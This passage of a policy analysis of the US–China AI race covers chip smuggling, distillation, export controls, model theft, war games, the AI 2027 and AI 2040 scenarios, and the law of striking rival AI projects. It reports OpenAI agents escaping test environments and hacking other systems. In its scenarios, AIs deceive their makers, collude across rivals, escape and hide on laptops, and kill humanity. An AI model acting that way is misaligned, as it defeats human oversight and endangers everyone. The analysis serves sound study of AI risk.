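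Smuggling is hard to measure because everyone involved hides it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000.

Renting foreign computing power was legal, and China came to do a great deal of it. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that China's use of foreign cloud computing amounted to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and was heading for 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that Huawei's total sales of the 910C, then its main AI chip, had come to about 690,000 by March 2026. Counting only chips in China therefore makes the American advantage look larger than it has been.

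A developer can copy from a stronger model by sending it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. This method, called distillation, requires only the access any customer has. Each improvement in the American model gives the follower better training material. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, and three US security agencies also took up the issue.

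In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), the Chinese commentator She Zongming argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese progress depends on copying, because Moonshot improved its model after defences against copying were in place. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to new designs, including a more efficient training method. The timing is weak evidence for She's argument, since Moonshot could have collected outputs from American models earlier, but nobody has shown that copying explains most of the progress either.

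Ideas also spread legally when researchers publish papers, change jobs and study open models. Interconnects describes Kimi K3 as the product of good work on methods the whole field already knows. Export controls cannot prevent ideas from spreading in these ways. A national project could stop publishing, but its own researchers would then lose outside criticism of their work.

### From looser chip sales to tighter ones

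In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Until then the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy was the H20, a much weaker chip designed to comply with US export controls. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so 100,000 of them would add more computing power than Cottier and Bye found running at Horinger.

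Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. But that only works if Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips in place of Huawei ones. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, imported chips add to China's total and shorten the American lead.

The government tightened its chip controls in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such computing power.

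That would matter a great deal, because a model that starts two months behind the frontier is eight months behind after six months without a successor, and 14 months behind after a year. But the report describes a complete loss of access, and whether that happens will depend on how many licences the government grants and how well it enforces the rule. The report also covers only one company, and a rival with more Huawei chips might take Moonshot's place. Parekh suggests that the three sets of curbs together could stretch the American lead to about nine months, from between three and six.

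### Theft

A rival could avoid all these delays by stealing a finished model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If an American model of the same size used one byte per weight, it would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in about six hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, the same theft would take 26 days, giving security staff much longer to notice.

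Training methods are harder to protect than the models themselves, since an employee can memorise an important idea and explain it to someone else in an afternoon. Methods may also be more useful to a rival, because a stolen model soon becomes outdated, while a better training method improves every later model.

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded that no existing American AI data centre was secure against a determined attack by a state such as China. Much of the equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and some weaknesses are so basic that the owners would have to design new sites to fix them. They warned supporters of a national project that if the government pools the country's best researchers and models before securing them, it may be building superintelligence for China as well.

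Security at the leading laboratories had not improved much by October 2026. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another state can steal most of it overnight, and writes that the laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against state attackers. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A company that has trouble containing its models will probably also have trouble protecting itself against foreign intelligence services.

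Attackers are getting better tools too. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

If China stole an American model, the United States would still have more chips for running it and training its successor, at least for as long as export controls lasted. But it would lose the period in which it alone had the model, and the safety argument for racing depends on that period.

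### How much safety work a lead could buy

Supporters of racing hope to spend part of a lead on safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a sense of how much time this might take. Each plan assumes less political will than the one before:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of slow, controlled development.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work.
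- **Plan C:** a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company does what it can with little computing power and little support from the leadership.

Plan E covers the case where hardly anyone makes an effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the plans differ in how seriously people take the danger as well as how much time they have.

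Almost all the measured gaps fall within Plan C's range, though the eight to ten months found on secret questions may slightly exceed it. Raschka's three months is near the bottom of that range, and Epoch's six to seven months in cybersecurity is near the top. No recent measurement reaches the one-year minimum for Plan B. To carry out Plan B, an American national project would have to at least quadruple a three-month lead or extend a seven-month lead by about 70%. The Harris brothers' findings suggest that the project should start with security. Unreleased models might already make the true lead long enough, but a government would take a great risk by assuming so.

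Three months is probably too short to solve the main problem, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks researchers can probably solve it, but not that quickly, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with him.

A national project would have an advantage over a single company because a government that controlled all the leading American laboratories could use the country's whole lead over China for a pause. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, against 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If eight points correspond to four months, as in Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, the five-point gap equals about two and a half months. A company that paused for longer might be overtaken by another American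 company before China caught up.

A national project that used its lead to pause would have to know how long the lead was. Suppose officials believe they are seven months ahead and pause for five, to keep a margin of two. If the true lead is only three months, they restart two months behind.

Parrack suggests that a leading laboratory use its extra computing power for safety instead of giving up months of its lead. A laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese competitor could match the competitor's research effort with about 29% of its own chips. It could keep its lead while using the other 71% for safety, security and customers. If it used 57% for research, it would have twice the competitor's research effort and still pull further ahead. This plan requires the advantage in chips to last and the models to stay secret, but it doesn't require a long lead in models. It also doesn't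 require a national project, since the government could limit research spending at all American laboratories by law.

### Why a month may be worth more or less in an intelligence explosion

Most measurements of the lead assume that progress continues at roughly its present speed. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of the same number of months could mean a far larger difference in ability.

Suppose AI research becomes ten times as fast once a country's models pass a certain level, and the United States reaches that level three months before China. By the time China gets there, the United States has made 30 months' worth of progress at today's pace. If it had paused for two of those three months to work on safety, it would have made only ten months' worth. Because each month of pausing would mean giving up ten months of progress, officials might refuse to pause when researchers most wanted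 them to.

Chips could matter more than the head start, because an automated research workforce runs on them. If China has one-ninth of the American computing power, and research speed grows with the square root of computing power, its intelligence explosion would run at a third of the American speed. For example, the United States might reach the threshold three months before China and then progress at ten times the normal pace. Three months after China reaches the threshold, the United States would have made 60 months' worth of progress beyond that point and China ten. China's lag would have grown from three months to five, assuming neither country stole or copied the other's work. A leader with this advantage could stay ahead through a longer pause than its lead in released models suggests.

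For safety, however, the same months might be worth less, because faster AI does not make people think faster. If development continues at ten times today's pace, researchers get about three days to study what is now a month's worth of progress, whereas a three-month pause gives them three months to study one system. AI systems could do much of the safety research, but someone would first have to establish that those systems were trustworthy.

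A single theft would also do more damage. If a rival stole the model on the day it passed the threshold, the rival could start its own intelligence explosion at once, and the leader's only remaining advantage would be its extra chips.

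## What war games and written scenarios suggest

No country has yet raced to superintelligence against a rival that refused to cooperate, so researchers have explored the possibility through war games and written scenarios. In a war game, people play governments and companies and respond to one another's moves. In a written scenario, the writers choose every move and try to make each one believable.

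War games and written scenarios can reveal moves that nobody had considered and moments when one decision rules out many others. They are useful for planning because officials are often unprepared for crises they could partly have foreseen. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) cites the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as events that overturned a president's plans.

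Neither war games nor written scenarios can establish how likely an outcome is. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of happening as written. Playing a war game many times does not produce a reliable probability either, because the results depend on the rules, the starting position and the players. For example, a game that starts with two countries racing to build AI cannot show whether they would race.

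### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four or more teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete for researchers, chips and data to build AI that would transform the world. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or four to five hours each. An interviewer then asked the three lead facilitators which events kept recurring.

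In these games, the teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. When the blocs raced, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Some teams used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan, and the resulting chip shortages slowed AI development without stopping it. Players stole models or secret methods in nearly every game, and rival teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so a large, lasting lead for one national project would have been unusual.

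Cooperation usually came only after governments had taken charge of their companies, through nationalisation in China or public-private partnerships in the United States. A government that controls its companies can make promises on their behalf, so a national project could be a step towards a deal as well as a way to race. But players who had agreed to slow down still found it hard to trust each other, and many cheated. American elections also disrupted long-term plans.

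Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war. It also made them more willing to accept China finishing first, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They now think the best outcomes often require such a guarantee for both democratic and non-democratic governments. In the formal models, this guarantee would raise the value a leader puts on its rival's safe victory, which strengthens the case for holding back.

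These findings are the recollections of three people, who say "often" and "usually" but give no counts. The same three people designed the game, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that American players had trouble switching between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders deserves even less trust.

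The players in RAND's "Day After" exercises on AGI are senior American officials who meet after an AI crisis has begun and have to decide what to do. The exercises are a good way to find missing plans and unclear responsibilities. They are much less useful for studying refusal, because a rival's reaction is only as realistic as the organisers make it.

### The AI Futures Project's games

In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes about 100 war games run by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he leads. About 90 of them start a few months before AI takes over AI research, with the United States and China already racing. Over six or seven turns, which cover about a year, the players do what they think their character really would do.

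By the end of a war game there is usually a superintelligence, and people have put it in charge of more and more things to beat their rivals. Whether it then takes over depends on whether the person playing the AIs decides that they share human goals, so the games can't be used to estimate how likely loss of control is. They do show how players respond to warnings. In one game, AIs at several companies warned everyone they could that they probably couldn't make the next generation safe, and the chief executives ordered them to go faster.

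In many games the American and Chinese leaders eventually agreed to shut down their data centres, usually after an AI had escaped and usually too late. Three or four games ended with an international body controlling most of the world's chips and slowly restarting AI development, while at least one of the two governments ran a secret project on smuggled chips and an escaped AI hid on people's laptops. Leaders who had let the race get out of control changed their policy once they were frightened enough. A leader could prepare for that moment by having a draft agreement and the inspection equipment ready.

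In about ten other games, the United States and China had already agreed informally to slow down. These went much better on average, though some still failed. In roughly two of them, the countries limited computing power without checking how anyone used it, made little progress on safety, and then raced again under a new American administration.

Ten games are too few to measure a failure rate. If two out of ten failed by chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A more basic problem is that the rival has already agreed to a deal when the games in the better set begin, so comparing the two sets suggests that a deal is worth having but not how to get one.

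### The two endings of "AI 2027"

The Project used some of its games as research for "AI 2027", a scenario it published in April 2025. In the story, China steals a leading American model in early 2027 and pools its computing power. By autumn, AI does most of the research at the leading American company, which is only about two months ahead of China. Staff then find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and a small committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it.

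In the race ending, the committee continues because China is so close behind. The AI designs its own successor, and the American and Chinese systems arrange a peace treaty that is really a deal between the machines. In 2030 the two systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts the system down, brings in outside researchers and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, the president preserves the lead by giving the company most of its American competitors' computing power. The United States then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and China's AI secretly betrays the Chinese government.

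This second ending is close to what supporters of a national project hope for, but much has to go right to reach it. The project must solve alignment within months, although Kokotajlo now says that even a year would probably be too short. The Chinese AI must also be disloyal to China. Even then, a handful of people end up controlling the world's most powerful system. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists tyranny by "a single unconstrained actor" as a danger alongside war and loss of control.

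The race ending also has weak points. Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that a world with such advanced technology would have much better defences. For instance, real-time sequencing of viruses would probably detect a pathogen that was spreading quietly. If defences improve as fast as weapons, a small lead in AI is less likely to be decisive, so the committee had less reason to fear coming second.

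### "AI 2040: Plan A"

In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of a sequel to "AI 2027" in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. "AI 2027" was a forecast, but the sequel's launch text, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the new scenario as what "should happen, not what will happen" and says superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

In Plan A, the United States and China make a verified deal in 2029 and later bring in other countries. It rests on four principles:

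- **Buy time.** Nobody may let AI systems set off an intelligence explosion. Development continues at a slower pace and stops at about the level of the best human experts until researchers have solved alignment.
- **Publish the research.** Data centres that train advanced AI post records of their work for anyone to read. The models themselves and customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries are allowed to catch up, so that nobody has an overwhelming lead.
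- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres built under it.

Under the deal, each government supervises its own companies while the others watch, without a world regulator. This arrangement is almost the opposite of a national project, which concentrates AI in one place and keeps it secret.

The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because China could read the published research, but it would still have more computing power. Kokotajlo thinks the first verification equipment would cost a few billion dollars and might take 6 to 18 months to install in a crash programme. Until then, inspectors could walk through the data centres and check that the chips were cold.

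### How the plan deals with cheating

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that inspectors would trace chips through factory and sales records and move them to monitored sites. The authors expect inspectors to find 98.5% of them. A supplement quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China, with a year's head start, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The middle estimate equals about 1.5 million H100 chips.

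According to the paper, a secret project of this size would be too slow to matter for a decade or more, but that depends heavily on its exact size. Suppose an unrestricted company with 50 million H100-equivalents would need one year to reach superintelligence. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a secret project with 500,000 would need ten years, but one with 1.5 million would need less than six. A secret project could also use everyone else's published research. The plan therefore holds back new algorithms, which leak, and lets the number of chips grow, since chips are harder to steal.

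A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks this is not enough, because open research might lead to a method that needs only a modest number of chips. The commenter would restrict publication, as governments do with nuclear weapons research. But if only the two governments knew the method, each could use it in secret, so they would have to trust each other far more than Plan A requires.

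Kokotajlo has a good general answer to people who worry about hidden projects. If a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant data centres that already exist could do it in months, so the present situation is even more dangerous than a deal with some cheating. This is a reason to prefer the deal to an open race, though it is less reassuring to a government that expects to win.

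The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that China would not bother with one. A reader of its blog raises a different objection, that China would gain anyway because the agreement would slow the United States down.

This is partly true, and it is one reason China might sign, since a country that is losing a race gains from a tie. But China's open projects would also have to slow down, and they would lose some of the help they now get from American advances. The secret project improves China's position only if it has a real chance of winning or goes undetected long enough to be useful later. A 10% chance of a hidden Chinese superintelligence would still worry Washington a lot.

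### What happens if the deal collapses

The plan lets the world build far more computing power than it has now. This extra computing power, which the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder", makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. A country that was one year from superintelligence when the deal began might be only a month away four years later.

*Plan A* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips could require a regular code from the rival country to keep working. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes this as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It would avoid one of MAIM's worst problems, since a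 missile strike on Virginia is much more likely to start a world war than the loss of a data centre in Mongolia.

Davidson doubts that a rival would believe the threat to destroy its data centres. A country that carried out the threat would lose its own data centres in return, and much of its economy might depend on them by then. It might tolerate the cheating instead. Kokotajlo agrees about moderate violations, which he thinks governments would deal with through tariffs and arguments. He expects them to use the threat only if they feared something worse than economic ruin.

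Kokotajlo describes a dangerous middle case in which a new American president strongly favours AI and alignment research makes some real progress. Several American companies then say they can build superintelligence safely. Other countries have doubts but are not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so they let the companies go ahead. Kokotajlo's biggest worry about the whole plan is that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake.

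Davidson's deal would limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve. If it failed, a racing country would first have to build data centres, which takes years. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that safer methods may need a lot of extra computing power. The choice partly depends on whether the greater danger seems to be the deal collapsing, which favours Davidson's version, or secret projects, which favour Kokotajlo's.

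All these safeguards apply only to a rival that has signed an agreement, because one that rejects talks would never put its data centres in Canada.

### Whether both governments would accept it

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that better verification cannot settle who gets to be ahead. Plan A offers China American algorithms and time to catch up to win its participation, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

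Kokotajlo replies that the two sides can bargain over the terms and that the American advantage in chips is one thing they could trade. This works if both governments fear superintelligence more than a somewhat weaker position. If either cares mainly about staying ahead, they may find no terms both would accept, however good the inspections are.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for making decisions. The plan explains how everyone will see a worrying experiment but not who can stop it. This omission is deliberate, based on the expectation that governments will argue over each case at first and develop formal rules later. The gap matters most during the early years, when trust is lowest and regulators have the least experience.

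Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, according to the summary published with his interview. Even then, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts something like the plan and avoids catastrophe. They are personal estimates, and Kokotajlo has already changed the one for adoption, according to Lawfare.

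Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders would probably refuse a deal now, because they are not very worried about loss of control and expect their position to improve with time. They might change their minds if they saw that the American advantage in chips would keep them behind. Asked which country was less likely to want a deal, Kokotajlo guessed the United States, because whoever is ahead tends to think things are going well.

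### The plans without a deal

The scenario gives an American president five options. Its letters do not match the similar ones that Greenblatt uses for levels of political will.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China and slows down for about a decade |
| B | Slows down a little for safety and sabotages Chinese AI to stay ahead |
| C | Slows down only as far as its existing lead allows, probably by a few months |
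| D | Lets its companies race at full speed |
| S | Seeks to shut down advanced AI development altogether |

Plan B comes closest to the case of a national project facing a rival that refuses a safety agreement. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh published on the Project's blog before the scenario came out, describes an earlier version in three steps. The government first builds a lead of at least a year, working with AI projects that cooperate and sabotaging those that do not. It then develops the most capable AI it can still control. Finally, it uses the lead for alignment research, most of which the AI does.

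Marsh thinks Plan A would at least halve the risk of an AI takeover or a dictatorship compared with Plan B. Plan B's main problem is that it has no good way to end. The United States could try to impose its will on China by force, or hand control to AI systems it does not fully trust in order to win sooner. China could see either coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. The two countries could also make a deal later, but by then China would have spent years making its own chips amid hostility, and inspectors would find it harder to account for them all. Plan B also gives leaders an excuse for secrecy, which makes it easier for them to seize power at home.

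Even so, Marsh ranks Plan B above Plans C and D. Without government oversight, at least one company would very probably rush towards a superintelligence it could not control, and the danger of war with China might be just as high. This gives some support for a government taking control of its AI industry if it has really failed to get a deal, as long as it uses that control to slow down.

The comparison between Plans A and B is not quite fair. According to Astral Codex Ten, the American government in Plan A makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they really might. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that nobody has worked out the alternatives in nearly as much depth. A wise and restrained government might also do better under Plan B than the plan's critics expect, although it would be more likely to get a deal in the first place.

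In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. A president who turned to these scenarios for guidance on handling a Chinese refusal would therefore find one caused by American terms.

Preparing for Plan B might make a deal more or less likely, depending on which side is reluctant. Marsh points out that if the United States becomes better able to race or to sabotage Chinese data centres, China does worse without an agreement and has more reason to want one. But if the United States is the reluctant side, the same preparations make racing look safer to American leaders, who may then reject terms they would otherwise have accepted.

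## When coercion or force against a rival's AI project could be justified

A leading state that cannot get a safety agreement may try to slow its rival down, as the United States does in the "Plan B" scenario. It could block chip exports to the rival, secretly sabotage its training runs or bomb its data centres. Each of these has to meet a different standard, and a good case for blocking exports does little to justify bombing.

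In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) criticises the international rules on military force for covering only the start and conduct of wars and neglecting the peacetime preparations in which states develop technologies such as AI. A state that refuses every limit and builds superintelligence in peacetime therefore breaks no rule on the use of force. If it has signed no treaty limiting AI, other states have no agreement to enforce against it.

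### Pressure through law and trade

States have no general duty to trade with each other. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act, such as refusing to sell chips, "retorsion". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs, though it did break a trade treaty between the two countries.

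Export controls can still conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. China filed a WTO complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States relies on an exception for essential security interests and says each country may judge for itself when the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, but the WTO's appeals body stopped working later that year, so China has little prospect of an enforceable ruling.

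A country can lawfully persuade others not to sell chips to a rival, but the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists a naval blockade of another country's ports as an act of aggression.

If a rival has broken a legal duty, a state can go further than retorsion and take countermeasures, which means suspending a legal duty it owes the rival. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to take precautions against catastrophic AI risk, partly because of the right to life. If courts accepted this, a government that raced to build AI without precautions would be in breach even if it had signed no safety agreement, and other states could respond with countermeasures. But the duty would also bind the leading state, which would have weak grounds for objecting to China's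 conduct if it were cutting its own safety testing to stay ahead.

Economic pressure is the easiest option to justify morally, but it still needs justification. Limits on advanced chips mainly affect AI developers, while a general embargo would harm millions of people who have no say in what their country's laboratories build.

### Spying and sabotage

International law has no general ban on espionage, although almost every country punishes it under its own laws. Stealing a rival's model is therefore easier to defend than damaging it. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wants the United States to prepare to copy or steal Chinese AGI if China develops it first, and thinks China's own record of theft would justify this. China's thefts would not make American theft lawful, but a government that only spies hardly needs that justification.

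Sabotage is harder to classify. The usual guide is the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding work that legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-linked centre in Estonia. The experts compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of ordinary weapons. They agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, because it destroyed equipment, but disagreed about whether it was also an "armed attack", the more serious category that gives the victim a right of self-defence.

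Secretly corrupting a rival's training run would destroy nothing physical, so most lawyers would probably not consider it a use of force, though France has said that a cyber operation without physical effects might sometimes count as force. It could still be unlawful intervention, because each state is free to decide its own technology policy and sabotage takes that decision away.

A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project might plead necessity, meaning that breaking international law was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Under the conditions that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state also loses the plea if it helped create the danger, which would be a serious problem for a country that had spent years racing to build advanced AI.

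| Measure | Usual legal class | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Unfriendly but lawful | Needs no special justification outside trade treaties |
| Stealing a model | No general international ban | Needs none under international law, but breaks the rival's own laws |
| Corrupting a training run | Probably unlawful intervention, short of force | A countermeasure against an earlier breach, or necessity |
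| Wrecking chips through a cyberattack | Use of force, possibly an armed attack | Self-defence or the Security Council |
| Bombing a data centre | Use of force and an armed attack | Self-defence or the Security Council |

The United States has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. By that standard, China could lawfully respond with force if American sabotage destroyed Chinese chips. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That may be right, but China's likely restraint would not affect its legal right to respond.

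A saboteur also cannot be sure which row of the table its operation will fall into. Lawyers judge an operation largely by its effects, and Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that cyberattackers have struggled to predict these. Malware meant to slow a data centre could spread to a hospital or cause a fire.

### Armed attack

The UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against other states, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Some versions of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would involve publicly threatening to bomb a rival's data centres, and such a threat is probably unlawful if the bombing itself would be.

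Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Those who read it narrowly think a state must wait until an attack has at least begun. Others think an older right to act against an imminent attack survived the Charter. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

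The United States and Britain accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and over the past two decades they have come to read "imminent" more loosely. Their lawyers now consider, among other things, whether a state faces its last chance to act effectively. In 2002 the Bush administration went further and claimed a right to strike even when the time and place of an enemy attack were uncertain, but few governments agreed. In 2004 a panel advising the UN secretary-general concluded that a state may respond to an imminent threat by itself but must take a more distant one to the Security Council. Every member of the Council, including the United States, had voted to condemn Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor.

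A rival that is months from superintelligence is not necessarily months from attacking anyone, because it must first finish the system, gain a large enough advantage from it, and decide to use it against other states. Delaney points out that there is no threshold at which being a week ahead brings supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap. Even the "last chance" reading assumes an enemy that intends to attack, so it does not cover a government that wants superintelligence to cure diseases or get rich.

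In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard argue for loosening the rule so that AI systems could lawfully authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent. They describe their position as controversial and "highly provocative", and it is far from existing law.

Self-defence is an even weaker justification for using force to prevent a loss of control. If a laboratory abroad accidentally released a superintelligence that killed people everywhere, no state would have attacked anyone. The plea of necessity fits better, but the International Law Commission does not allow it to excuse breaches of the most basic rules, including the ban on aggression. A state that bombed a data centre purely to prevent an accident would therefore have great difficulty defending the strike under current law.

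The UN Security Council could impose sanctions or authorize force against a rival's AI project if it considered the project a "threat to the peace", even if no attack was imminent. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. This could work against a small country, but not against China or the United States, because either could veto the resolution.

### Applying the just-war tests

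Some acts are illegal but still defensible. An independent commission reached that conclusion about NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the UN Security Council had not authorised. Philosophers have their own tests for whether going to war is justified, from a tradition much older than the UN Charter.

Suppose State B has nuclear weapons and has rejected inspections. State A's intelligence agencies think B is six months from superintelligence, and A is considering a missile strike on B's three largest data centres.

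A state needs a just cause to use force against a rival's AI project. Preventing human extinction would clearly be one, and so, for most philosophers, would preventing conquest. Preventing the rival from becoming richer or more influential would not. Whether the state has a just cause therefore depends on what it thinks the rival's system would do and how good its evidence is. A refusal of inspections is weak evidence, because states refuse inspectors for many reasons. If only one in 20 states that refuse is close to superintelligence, and intelligence agencies judge nine cases in ten correctly, then most of their alarms will be false. They will be right only about a third of the time when they conclude that a rival is close. The United States and Britain acted on a false alarm in 2003, when they invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

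Officials would also depend on experts with interests of their own. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players faced a Chinese "moonshot" programme to build AGI. They had to judge the technical claims behind the programme's timeline and those made by an American company seeking government support. A company in that position has a reason to make the rival look close to AGI.

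The test of last resort is hard for a government in a hurry to meet. To pass it, A should already have offered less intrusive inspections, tightened its export controls and proposed a halt that would also bind its own laboratories. If these steps would take more than six months to work, A can reasonably say that waiting for them means giving up. It can't say so if it had years to make a balanced offer and never made one. So far, this is true of both Washington and Beijing.

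A must also have a reasonable chance of success, which requires more than destroying buildings, because B has saved copies of its model and probably has other sites. A six-month delay is worth fighting for only if A has a plan for using the time, such as restarting negotiations after the shock of the attack. Otherwise B will probably rebuild in secret, as Iraq did after Osirak. A would need to survive B's response as well. CNAS reports that the war with Iran took "a tremendous toll" on American munitions, which would make this a bad time for the United States to start a larger war.

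Legitimate authority is partly a domestic matter. In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, although presidents have often used force without seeking its approval. A president who secretly ordered a strike or sabotage on the advice of a few officials and AI executives would have a weak claim to authority. Approval by the UN Security Council would be best, but B could veto it.

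Proportionality means that the harm a strike prevents must outweigh the harm it causes. The gravest cost is the risk of nuclear war.

Whether a strike would save lives on balance depends on how reliable A's intelligence about B's project is and how likely the strike is to start a nuclear war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing all 8 billion people, a strike would have a 25% chance of preventing B from ever building it, and a nuclear war would kill 2 billion. If A's intelligence is right with probability p, the strike saves an average of p × 0.2 × 0.25 × 8 billion lives, or 0.4p billion. The average number of lives lost is 2 billion times the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war. The two are equal when that chance is 0.2p. The table gives the risk of nuclear war below which the strike would save more lives than it took.

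| Chance that A's intelligence is right | A has stopped its own project | A will build a system half as dangerous | A will build one just as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| 60% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| 30% | 6% | 3% | 0% |

Whether A is justified in using force depends as much on what it is building as on what it knows. If A intends to finish its own equally dangerous system, a successful strike only changes which side creates the danger, so even a tiny chance of nuclear war would make the strike unjustified. A could reply that B might use its system for conquest, but B can say the same about A.

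A missile strike on a nuclear power could easily carry a risk of war above 18%, which would make it unjustified even in the most favourable cell. Covert sabotage is easier to justify if it is much less likely to cause a war. With a 5% chance of stopping the project and 90% certainty, A could accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 3.6%, as long as it had stopped its own work.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 20% chance of extinction. Someone who put that chance at 50% would accept a 45% risk of nuclear war in the top left cell, and someone who put it at 2% would accept only 1.8%. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) argues that such figures express subjective confidence rather than ordinary odds, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them. The danger could still be real, but a leader who multiplies a guess by 8 billion lives can make almost any war look proportionate,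 especially if the leader also counts the generations that would never be born.

A rule that justified one country's strike on a rival's AI project would also justify a strike by the rival. Gunitsky notes that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. American developers are ahead, so a general right to attack whoever is closest to superintelligence would first permit an attack on the United States.

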